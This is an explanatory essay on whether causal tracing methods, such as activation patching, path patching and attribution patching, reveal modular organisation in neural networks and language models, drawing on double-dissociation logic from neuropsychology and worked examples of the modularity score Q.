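# Whether causal tracing of upstream inputs reveals modular organisation in neural networks

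## Background and the claim at issue

Causal tracing is a family of methods for finding which earlier parts of a neural network cause the activity of its later parts. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as systematic intervention on a model's internal representations to uncover and quantify the causal paths from particular inputs or computations to some measure of the model's behaviour. Researchers who use causal tracing often find that some later parts share one set of causes while other later parts share a different set. The claim at issue is that this pattern shows the network consists of modules, parts that each do a job largely independently of the rest.

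*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) traced the neurons that matter for 46 tasks in six large language models. It found largely separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, a division that resembles the one neuroscientists find in the human brain. Whether tracing can support the conclusion that these models are modular depends on several assumptions.

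### Inside a transformer

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large model has billions, until the network's outputs are good, and nobody chooses what each neuron detects. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with the network's input. A claim about what a neuron does is therefore a claim about how its activation varies and how that variation affects later parts of the network.

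Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each next token from those before it. At every token position it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts as an embedding, a set of numbers that stands for the token, and each layer then adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

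$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it leaves the previous layer, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of the layer's two components. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) Because layers only add, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the earlier components have written into it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the stream a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it.

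The two components do different work. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which operate in parallel and each add their own result to the stream. A head moves information from one token position to another. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for instance, a head could carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model has to produce the verb. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one weight matrix to get the activations of a large set of neurons, and by a second matrix to write the result back:

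$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

with $\sigma$ the nonlinear function and $b_1$, $b_2$ constants that the network learns. When researchers speak of the neurons of a language model they usually mean these hidden units. There are a great many: a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.

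Parts of the network upstream of a unit come earlier in this computation and can influence it, while downstream parts come later and can be influenced by it. In a transformer, the upstream parts of a unit lie in earlier layers, at the same token position or earlier ones. The residual stream connects distant layers directly, so layer 40 can read what a neuron in layer 3 wrote. Two groups of units in the same late layer and at the same position therefore have the same possible upstream causes, but they may depend on different ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can write to completely separate sets of directions in the stream and so not interact. Researchers therefore have to measure which of the influences allowed by the network's layout actually occur.

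### Features, ablations and circuits

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them inconvenient units for such measurements. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make tracing difficult because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the link between them stands for as many as 25 relations that cannot be considered separately.

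For this reason, much recent work uses features instead. In the usual technical sense, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Suppose that whenever the subject of a sentence is plural, one neuron rises by two units, a second rises by one and a third falls by one. The pattern (2, 1, −1) is a direction, and how far the layer's activations point along it measures how strongly the feature is present. A single neuron is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. Directions need not be perpendicular to each other, so a network may hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Under their definition, a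 straight direction is only the best-studied form.

To find feature directions, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of feature activations, and its decoder uses these to approximately rebuild the original as a weighted sum of directions. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total feature activity, which favours explaining each input with few features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, so the features may not capture all of the model's activity.

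Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. The experimenter can set the activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Han and colleagues mainly used the last option, with pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The model processes the first sum while some of its neurons are set to the values they had on the second. If the answer moves from 101 towards 102, those neurons carried information about the number that changed. Setting the same neurons to zero is less precise because it also removes whatever they contribute equally to both sums.

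A circuit is a subset of a network's components, together with the connections between them, that carries out one task. The components can be features, neurons, heads or entire MLP layers. Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of research that use the word. In one, researchers collect a dataset of inputs that exercise some ability and look for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's performance on that dataset. In the other, researchers explain the model's output on a single input.

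In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, traced the features behind its answer, "Austin", and sorted related features by hand into groups. When they inhibited the "Dallas" group, activity in the "Texas" group fell, while the features that lead the model to name a capital changed little. This suggests two separable parts, but a circuit is not necessarily a module, because the definition of a circuit allows the circuits for two quite different tasks to share most of their components. A division that appears on this one prompt may also be absent on others.

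### The argument from tracing to modules

The inference runs as follows. A researcher traces the causes of many features, puts features with common upstream causes into one group, and concludes that the groups are modules. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Tracing finds real causes. The upstream parts that the method picks out do drive the features in question, in the network itself.
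2. Researchers apply tracing to the right units. The neurons, heads or directions whose causes and effects they measure are the ones in which the network carries out its computation.
3. Features with common causes share a function.
4. The grouping holds across inputs and tasks.

Therefore, the groups are the network's modules.

The tasks that Han and colleagues studied include matching a verb to its subject ("the key is", "the keys are") and adding two-digit numbers. Suppose a researcher finds a set of grammar features in the late layers of a model, active when a plural subject calls for a plural verb, and a set of arithmetic features, active when the model is about to complete a sum. Tracing suggests that a few hundred earlier neurons drive the grammar features and a few hundred others drive the arithmetic features, with hardly any overlap. The researcher concludes that the model has a grammar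 module and an arithmetic module. Han and colleagues made the same kind of inference, although they grouped tasks by the neurons behind the model's answers rather than features by their causes. What would have to be true for the researcher's conclusion to be right?

The first premise is that the neurons the researcher traced to the grammar features drive those features when the model runs normally. If the researcher replaces these neurons' activations on "the keys" with their activations on "the key", the grammar features should change. A correlation is not enough to show this, since a neuron might be active on every plural noun and have no effect on the verb. A calculated estimate of the effect is stronger evidence than a correlation but weaker than an intervention, which is why Han and colleagues followed their estimates with ablations. The premise also requires that the researcher has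 not missed a cause that grammar and arithmetic share, because the claim is that their causes are different. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can capture a genuine causal pathway without identifying the others that contribute to the same behaviour.

The second premise is that the units the researcher counts carry grammatical or arithmetical information without accidentally mixing the two. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) object to using whole attention heads and MLP blocks as units because such large components play many unrelated roles across the data, and to using single neurons because these are often polysemantic. Either choice could mislead in the example. If one head carries the number of the subject in some sentences and a digit of the sum in others, a trace at the level of heads would show a common cause for grammar and arithmetic, while a trace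 at the level of directions within the head's output might show none. Counting neurons can lead to the opposite error. If the model spreads one computation thinly over thousands of neurons, a researcher who keeps only the strongest few hundred for each task may mistake two samples of the same large set for two separate sets.

The argument also moves from causes to function. "Function" can refer to what a unit responds to or to what it does for the rest of the network. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) draws this distinction between upstream and downstream senses of similarity. Tracing a feature's causes bears on the upstream sense, but calling a group of grammar features a "module" also implies that they work together on grammar, which is the downstream sense. Features with the same causes could have different jobs. For example, the same plural-detecting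 neurons might drive one feature that helps to select "are" over "is" and another that helps the model keep count of the people in a story. The third premise is that such cases are rare enough to ignore. Features with the same job could also have different causes, since "86 + 15" and "eighty-six plus fifteen" might reach the arithmetic features by different routes. If this is common, grouping features by their causes will split a single module into several.

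Finally, the grouping has to hold across inputs. A grouping found on one sentence and one sum describes only those two inputs. A grammar module should also show up in questions, in long sentences with a clause between subject and verb, and in related tasks such as choosing a tense. An arithmetic module should cover more than the addition of two-digit numbers, or else be given a narrower name. The best test is probably an input that needs both abilities at once, such as a word problem whose answer has to fit into a grammatical sentence. If the two groups still have separate causes there, the fourth premise is well supported. If they merge, the earlier separation may have come from the researcher's choice of inputs, which never required both abilities at once.

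If all four premises hold, the researcher has groups of features that have separate, real causes, each do a job, and keep the same members from one input to another. But a module must also do its job largely independently of the other parts, and these groups could still exchange a good deal of information further downstream. The strength of the argument's conclusion therefore depends on how much exchange the definition of "module" allows.

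### What depends on the answer

Engineers value modules because they can work on each one separately. Lange and colleagues describe modular systems as made of subsystems that can be "independently analyzed, debugged, and recombined for new tasks". If the arithmetic group in the example is a true module, a researcher can learn how the model adds by studying that group alone. A developer can correct the model's mistakes in addition, or remove the ability altogether, with little risk of damaging its grammar.

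Templeton and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, some of which relate to deception, security vulnerabilities in code and the production of biological weapons. A developer might want to remove a model's ability to help produce biological weapons but keep its general knowledge of biology. This would go wrong if any of the premises were false. If tracing has missed a cause, the ability can survive by another route. If the units have several roles, removing them will also damage some harmless ability. If the units in a group share causes but no function, there is no single ability to remove. If the grouping holds only on the inputs tested, the model may pass its tests and fail in use. Barez and colleagues stress that even when researchers have identified a mechanism and confirmed by intervention that it is causal, they can still be unable to control the corresponding behaviour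 reliably.

The claim also matters scientifically. Han and colleagues take the resemblance between language models and brains as a sign that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems rather than an accident of biological evolution. One explanation for specialised brain regions is that using few neurons for each task saves energy. The training of the models they studied does not penalise the number of active neurons, so modules in these networks would show that specialisation can arise without such pressure. This reasoning holds only if the modules belong to the networks themselves and are not products of the method that found them.

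## What counts as a module

Two researchers can agree about how a network works and still disagree about whether it is modular if they define "module" differently. Bullinaria (2005), in a chapter on simulated brain damage in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, compares two definitions from psychology. Jerry Fodor's requires a module to be hard-wired, innate and closed to most outside information, while Max Coltheart's requires none of these properties. Bullinaria, calling himself a cynic, suggests that everyone might do better to avoid the word. Researchers who trace neural networks use it for at least six different things.

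### Interaction, encapsulation and wiring

The loosest notion comes from Herbert Simon's 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, which calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside each part. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If temperatures start out uneven, cubicles in the same room soon reach nearly the same temperature, but differences between rooms take far longer to fade. Predicting a cubicle's temperature over an hour requires information only about its own room, while predicting it over a day also requires the overall temperatures of the other rooms. Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, and it does not depend on what the parts are for, since every room could be an identical office.

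The philosopher Fodor put more weight on what information can enter a part. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he described modules as encapsulated, with little access to information elsewhere in the mind. Visual illusions are the standard example. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. An encapsulated part can still send its results everywhere, as vision does, so encapsulation does not require weak interaction in both directions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, take four requirements from this tradition: a module carries out only part of a larger function, operates only on certain types of input, can be damaged without affecting the other modules, and has restricted access to information outside its own state.

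Structural modularity concerns only the connections, which must be dense within parts and sparse between them, while functional modularity concerns what the parts do. Two identical copies of a network with no connection between them are perfectly modular in structure, encapsulated and completely decomposable, but they have no division of labour because both do the same job. Parts can also have distinct functions without being encapsulated. Lange and colleagues point out that knowing what an object is helps to locate it in a cluttered scene, so a part that identifies objects and a part that locates them may both work better if they exchange information. Functions can also be separable even when they use the same neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, note that two independent computations can each involve every neuron in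 a layer and still occupy separate directions.

### Selectivity and localisation

Researchers often look for functional modules by recording which units are selective, meaning that they respond more strongly to one kind of input than to another. Béna and Goodman borrow a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson to show that selectivity may reveal little about mechanism. A car's speedometer tracks speed closely, so recordings alone would make it look like an excellent candidate for a speed module, but it has no part in moving the car.

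Localisation means that a function depends on one region and not on others. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) distinguishes this from dedication, which means that the region serves no other function. In experiments published in 1930, Karl Lashley found that rats lost the ability to tell brightnesses apart when he destroyed the area striata, a visual region of the cortex, but not when he damaged other areas. Destroying the area striata also abolished the rats' habit of running a maze, as did destroying any other area of equal size. Brightness discrimination was therefore localised in a region that was not dedicated to it. Similarly, if tracing finds a compact set of neurons behind a model's arithmetic, the model may also need those neurons for tasks that nobody tested.

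### Scoring a division with Q

Once researchers have measured how strongly each pair of units is connected, or how similar the units are, they need a way to judge a proposed division into groups. The usual score is Q, which the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan developed for networks of all kinds. It is the share of all similarity that falls within groups, minus the share expected there by chance:

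$$Q = \sum_c \left(e_c - a_c^2\right).$$

Here $e_c$ is the fraction of total similarity that lies between members of group $c$, and $a_c$ is the fraction that belongs to members of $c$, counting their similarity to all units. If similarity were distributed at random while each unit kept its own total, a fraction of about $a_c^2$ would lie within group $c$.

Take four units, A, B, C and D. The similarity is 0.9 between A and B and between C and D, and 0.1 for each of the four pairs that cross this division. A unit's similarity to itself does not count. Each pair enters the sum twice, once from each side, so the total is

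$$2 \times (0.9 + 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1) = 4.4.$$

Similarities within the two groups sum to $2 \times (0.9 + 0.9) = 3.6$, about 0.82 of the total of 4.4. Every unit's similarities to the others sum to 1.1, so each group accounts for half the total, and the within-group share expected by chance is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Q is the difference between these shares, about 0.32. The wrong division, with A and C in one group and B and D in the other, has a within-group sum of 0.4 and a Q of about −0.41.

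If all six pairs instead have the same similarity, any division into two pairs puts a third of the total similarity within groups, compared with the half expected by chance, so Q is about −0.17. All other divisions also score below zero, so the best partition leaves all four units in one group, where the actual and expected shares are both 1 and Q is 0.

For $g$ groups of equal size, Q cannot exceed $1 - 1/g$, so the 0.32 in the example compares with a maximum of 0.5. Q also tends to be low in very small sets, because the chance term includes a unit's similarity to itself and the actual sum leaves it out. If the similarities in the example were 0.6 within the pairs and 0.4 across them, the correct division would score −0.07. This hardly matters with hundreds of units. The meaning of Q also depends on the data used to compute it. Béna and Goodman computed it from connections, which makes it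 a measure of structural modularity, while Lange and colleagues computed it from similarities in how units respond or affect the output. A high score does not show, in either case, that one group can do its job when the other is damaged.

### Double dissociation as a causal standard

Neuropsychologists, who infer the organisation of the mind from the effects of brain injury, have a test that Saha and colleagues call the gold standard for establishing modularity. Hans-Lukas Teuber defined it in 1955. The test requires one patient who does badly on task II but normally on task I, and another, with damage in a different place, who shows the reverse. Teuber wanted both patients because if an injury impairs only the harder of two tasks, both tasks may still depend on the same part of the brain, with the harder one needing more of it.

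Davies uses two patients, HM and KF, to show why the reverse case matters. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could not form new long-term memories, but his short-term memory was intact. Psychologists in the 1960s could easily explain this, since they believed that information reached long-term memory by passing through short-term memory, and HM's surgery might have damaged only the later stage. KF had the opposite problem. He could repeat only the first of two digits he heard, yet he learned new material normally. A single chain of stages could not explain KF's case, so psychologists turned to models in which information has a separate route into long-term memory.

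Even when two patients have opposite patterns of impairment, the damage may be to a single system. Suppose that one system serves two tasks, and that performance on task I holds up under mild damage but collapses under severe damage, while performance on task II declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient might score 95% on task I and 70% on task II, and a severely damaged one 20% and 40%. Each patient is better at a different task, although both have damage to the same system. Tim Shallice, who named such patterns resource artefacts in 1988, showed that they can be excluded by also requiring each patient to outperform the other on one task. The example fails this test because the mildly damaged patient scores higher on both tasks.

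The same check applies to neural networks. A researcher who ablates "grammar neurons" and "arithmetic neurons" should compare the effects of the two ablations on each task, and also compare performance on the two tasks after each ablation.

### Double dissociation without modules

Critics have argued that even a clean double dissociation need not come from separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, demonstrated this with a network that pronounces written words by way of their meaning. As Bullinaria describes it, letter units feed a hidden layer, which feeds 98 units for features of meaning. "Clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and correct errors. The network learned 40 concrete and abstract words, using all of its connections for both kinds.

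According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden layer severely impaired performance on abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units did more harm to concrete words. Concrete words have more features of meaning, so during training the network came to rely more on the clean-up units for them and more on the path from the letters for abstract words. Both kinds of word depended on both locations, but to different degrees.

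Double dissociations can also arise in systems with no distinct parts. Shallice considered two patients with blind patches in different places. One sees an object 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not one at 15 degrees, and the other has the reverse problem. This is a double dissociation, but the visual cortex is a continuous map, without separate modules for 9 and 15 degrees. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, compares a person allergic to prawns with a person allergic to peanuts. Each can eat what the other cannot, although both foods pass through the same digestive system and presumably differ only in a few late chemical steps. Chater adds that back-up strategies can also produce a double dissociation. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write well with it, while someone with injured legs can write on a blackboard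 from a chair but cannot reach the fruit.

Double dissociations may also arise by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) argued that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are the expected tails of a bell curve. Davies reports a larger test from 2006, in which Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained one network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of the connections. In 126 copies, performance on regular verbs stayed at 95% or more of its original level, while performance on irregular verbs fell to half or less. One copy showed the reverse, which completed the double dissociation.

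Davies replies that these cases refute a rule that few neuropsychologists ever held, namely that double dissociation proves modularity. In his view it is ordinary evidence, which can make one theory more probable relative to another. If $D$ is the double dissociation, $T_2$ the theory that there are two routes and $T_1$ the theory that there is one, then

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \cdot \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}.$$

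Based on Plunkett and Bandelow's results, $P(D \mid T_1)$ is about 1.3 in a million, which is the chance that two of their damaged copies, picked at random, would form a double dissociation. If random damage to a network with two routes produced double dissociations more often than that, observing one would favour two routes. Davies does not have the figure for a two-route network, and he notes that other evidence could still outweigh the result.

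Bullinaria replies that Plaut's result reflects a difference in terminology more than a difference in findings. The two locations in Plaut's network do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and the only dispute is whether to call them modules. In fully distributed networks, where each hidden unit contributes a little to everything, Bullinaria found double dissociations hard to produce. He obtained one by making irregular items about 30 times as frequent as regular ones and comparing light damage with heavy damage. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner looked for a stronger pattern that would settle the matter, which they called a reversed association. Across a set of cases, performance on two tasks rises together in some comparisons and moves in opposite directions in others. A single underlying quantity cannot produce this pattern if it always helps or always harms each task. Kadlec and van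 Rooij say Dunn and Kirsner showed that the pattern is enough to infer at least two processes, but two processes can still share most of their machinery.

Researchers who study artificial networks can answer the objection from chance more easily than Plaut's. They can choose the neurons before damaging them, test on new inputs, and compare the result with thousands of random ablations of the same size. Plaut's two lesions would pass all of these checks, because their effects differed for a systematic reason. A double dissociation in a language model is therefore good evidence that two functions depend unequally on two sets of units. To show that each set is dedicated to its function, researchers also have to find that removing all of one set leaves the other function nearly intact.

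### Sparse wiring without separate functions

If a network's structure guaranteed its function, researchers could identify modules from the connections alone, without these experiments. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this in a network they built to make specialisation easy. It has two densely connected sub-networks of 100 neurons, each of which receives its own image of a handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if they differ. In an ideal division of labour, each sub-network would recognise its own digit and send the other only a single bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

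Béna and Goodman varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the sub-networks, from a single connection in each direction up to all 10,000. The share of connections that lie within the sub-networks is $1/(1+p)$ and the share expected by chance is one half, so

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

They then measured specialisation in three ways. The first was how well a new output layer, connected to a sub-network through a bottleneck of five neurons, could learn to identify each digit. The second was where the 5% of weights most useful for recognising a given digit were located. The third was how similar a sub-network's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed.

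At a Q of 0.35, with about 18% of the possible cross-connections present, the sub-networks showed little or no specialisation. The bottleneck and activity-similarity measures began to rise only above 0.49, when fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections remained in each direction. The weight measure began to rise at a lower Q, but not substantially until about 0.4. In their 2025 study, Béna and Goodman used sub-networks of 25 neurons and replaced the weight measure with an ablation test, in which they silenced one sub-network and checked which digit the network then handled less well. Specialisation was again weak at Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5.

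The threshold probably does not apply to other networks. As Béna and Goodman acknowledge, the task requires so little communication that even a few connections may carry more than enough information to blur the division. Their later experiments show that wiring is only one influence on specialisation. Specialisation fell when the two digits tended to be the same. When both sub-networks saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. Specialisation also changed while the network was running, and with many cross-connections it dropped as soon as the sub-networks began to communicate.

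*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters reduced its accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs during training did lead them to specialise in different classes of input. How a network is trained can therefore affect its division of labour more than how sparsely its parts are connected.

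### What a claim of modularity must specify

"This network is modular" can be true in one of these senses and false in another. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to state:

- the units, such as neurons, attention heads or directions, and the layers they come from;
- the functions, each with a measure of performance that damage could lower;
- the degree of separation, including how much damage to one part may affect the other function and how this compares with random damage of the same size;
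- the range of inputs, including whether any of them require both functions at once.

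## Tracing causes by swapping activations

The first premise of the argument is that tracing finds real causes. Researchers who study artificial networks can test this more directly than neuropsychologists can, because they can run the same input twice and change a single internal value the second time. The basic method, activation patching, is slow, so researchers often estimate its result instead, and the estimates can be badly wrong.

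### One swap, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an attention head helps a model choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The contrasting input is "The key to the cabinet", which has the same length but calls for "is". The researcher also needs a score, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

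1. Run the model on the clean input, "The keys to the cabinet", and record the score, say 3.
2. Run it on the contrasting input, record the score, say −2, and store the head's output.
3. Run the clean input again, but overwrite the head's output with the stored one. The model recomputes everything downstream.
4. Record the new score. If it is 1, the swap has covered 2 of the 5 points that separate the two inputs.

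Since the weights and the text are the same in steps 1 and 3, only the head's output can have caused the change in score.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) connected such swaps to an existing theory of causes that act through intermediaries. In its example, a drug affects an illness directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the illness too, so aspirin is a mediator of the drug's effect. In a network, the change of input corresponds to the drug, and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

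Let $Y(x, z)$ be the score when the model reads input $x$ while one component has the value it would have on input $z$. If $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the changed one, the three effects are

$$\text{total} = Y(x', x') - Y(x, x),$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(x', x) - Y(x, x),$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(x, x') - Y(x, x).$$

The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but the component keeps its original activation. Activation patching measures the indirect effect, which is the change in output when the input stays the same but the component takes the activation it would have had under the new input. The two need not add up to the total effect, because the component's influence may depend on the rest of the input.

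Vig and colleagues swapped activations to study gender stereotypes in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of language models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured each effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect was $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. In a different set of sentences, where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, swapping 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as swapping all of them.

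### Where a model recalls a fact

Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the approach in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study where a model recalls facts, and called it causal tracing. In the first run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct completion is "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which obscures the subject, and the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the first run. In the notation above, the noisy prompt is $x$ and the clean prompt is $x'$.

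In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state, the residual stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs on that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6.

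Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration while holding the MLP outputs on that token at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce this pattern. The early states therefore seem to act through the MLP layers in the middle of the network, and Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls facts about a subject there. Other researchers dispute whether such results show where to edit a fact.

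### Isolating one connection

An ordinary swap measures a component's influence through all routes at once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to measure influence through a single connection. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their contrasting inputs had the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice and none was the obvious answer. The score, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one, averaged 3.56.

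To measure how a head affects a later part of the network (the receiver), the experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on the contrasting input. The heads in between keep their original outputs, so the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. After the receiver, the model computes as usual.

Wang and colleagues first took the model's output as the receiver. Patching any of three heads in the late layers sharply lowered the score, and patching either of two others raised it. The first three heads copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues then used these heads' queries, the vectors that determine which positions a head reads from, as the receivers, and found four earlier heads that steer the copying heads away from "John". Continuing backwards, they found a circuit of 26 heads.

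Path patching helps identify modules because it can distinguish two ways in which groups of features may share a cause. If an early neuron affects both a model's grammar features and its arithmetic features, it may affect each group separately, or it may affect only the grammar features, which then affect the arithmetic ones. In the second case, the groups have different immediate causes but are not independent. Attribution graphs apply the same idea to connections between features.

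### Estimating a swap from a gradient

Activation patching takes one run of the model for every component on every prompt. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and its MLP layers write 76,800 separate numbers into the residual stream at each token position. Current models are far larger. Attribution patching avoids most of this cost by estimating the effect of each swap from the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes:

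$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a$ is the component's activation on the clean input, $a'$ is its activation on the contrasting input, and $L$ is the score. The gradient is taken at $a$. A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradients for all components, so the procedure needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the formula is an older method, input times gradient, under a new name.

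The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way from $a$ to $a'$. Suppose instead that a component has no effect until its activation passes a threshold of 1:

$$L(a) = \max(0,\ a - 1).$$

Moving $a$ from 0 to 3 raises $L$ from 0 to 2. But the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is $3 \times 0 = 0$, and the researcher misses a real cause. Moving $a$ from 3 to 0 lowers $L$ by 2. The gradient at 3 is 1, so the estimate is $-3 \times 1 = -3$, which is 1.5 times the true effect. Attribution patching can therefore give different answers about the same component depending on which input the researcher calls clean.

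Errors of this kind are common in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components and found a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$), with the estimates about twice as large overall. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) checked the five attention heads with the largest measured effects in 14 combinations of model and task. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest true effects. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

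Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the swap. The size of the error is almost uncorrelated (0.04) with how sharply a neuron's own activation function curves, so researchers cannot spot unreliable estimates by inspecting the neuron alone.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

Integrated gradients repair the estimate by using the average gradient between the two activations:

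$$\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\big(a + t(a' - a)\big)\, dt.$$

In the threshold example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and 1 for the rest. Its average is 2/3, and $3 \times 2/3 = 2$ is the true effect. Going from 3 to 0 gives −2, which is also correct. In practice, researchers average the gradient over a limited number of points. With ten equal steps and the gradient taken at the midpoint of each, three points fall below the threshold and seven above it, so the estimate is $3 \times 0.7 = 2.1$.

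*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used this procedure, with ten steps, on one feature's activation at a time. This takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own series of runs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version that needs less compute, which moves the input embeddings gradually from one input to the other and uses the gradients along that path for all components. But every part of the network then changes together, so the result is no longer exact for a swap of one component.

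In Zhang and Wang's comparison, the slower, ten-step version reduced the error for GPT-2 on the two-names task from 18% to 3%. On factual prompts in another small model, Pythia-410M, it reduced the error only from 69% to 64%. The method should be exact with enough steps, so either ten were too few or something else was wrong. Zhang and Wang estimate that this version would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model with 8 billion parameters. Their alternative adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the direction of the swap. With five steps, it cut the error on the two-names task in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4%. However, it assumes that the score varies smoothly. In the threshold example, the gradient is constant around both 0 and 3, so a single second-order correction at either end would change nothing.

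For claims about modules, underestimating a neuron's effect is more worrying than overestimating it. If a neuron drives both grammar and arithmetic but the estimate misses its effect on grammar, the neurons identified for the two tasks will seem to overlap less than they do. Han and colleagues estimated effects by attribution patching, then ablated the neurons identified for each task and tested the model on the other tasks as well. These tests would expose a shared neuron that the estimate had missed for one task, but not one it had missed for both.

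### Causes that act together

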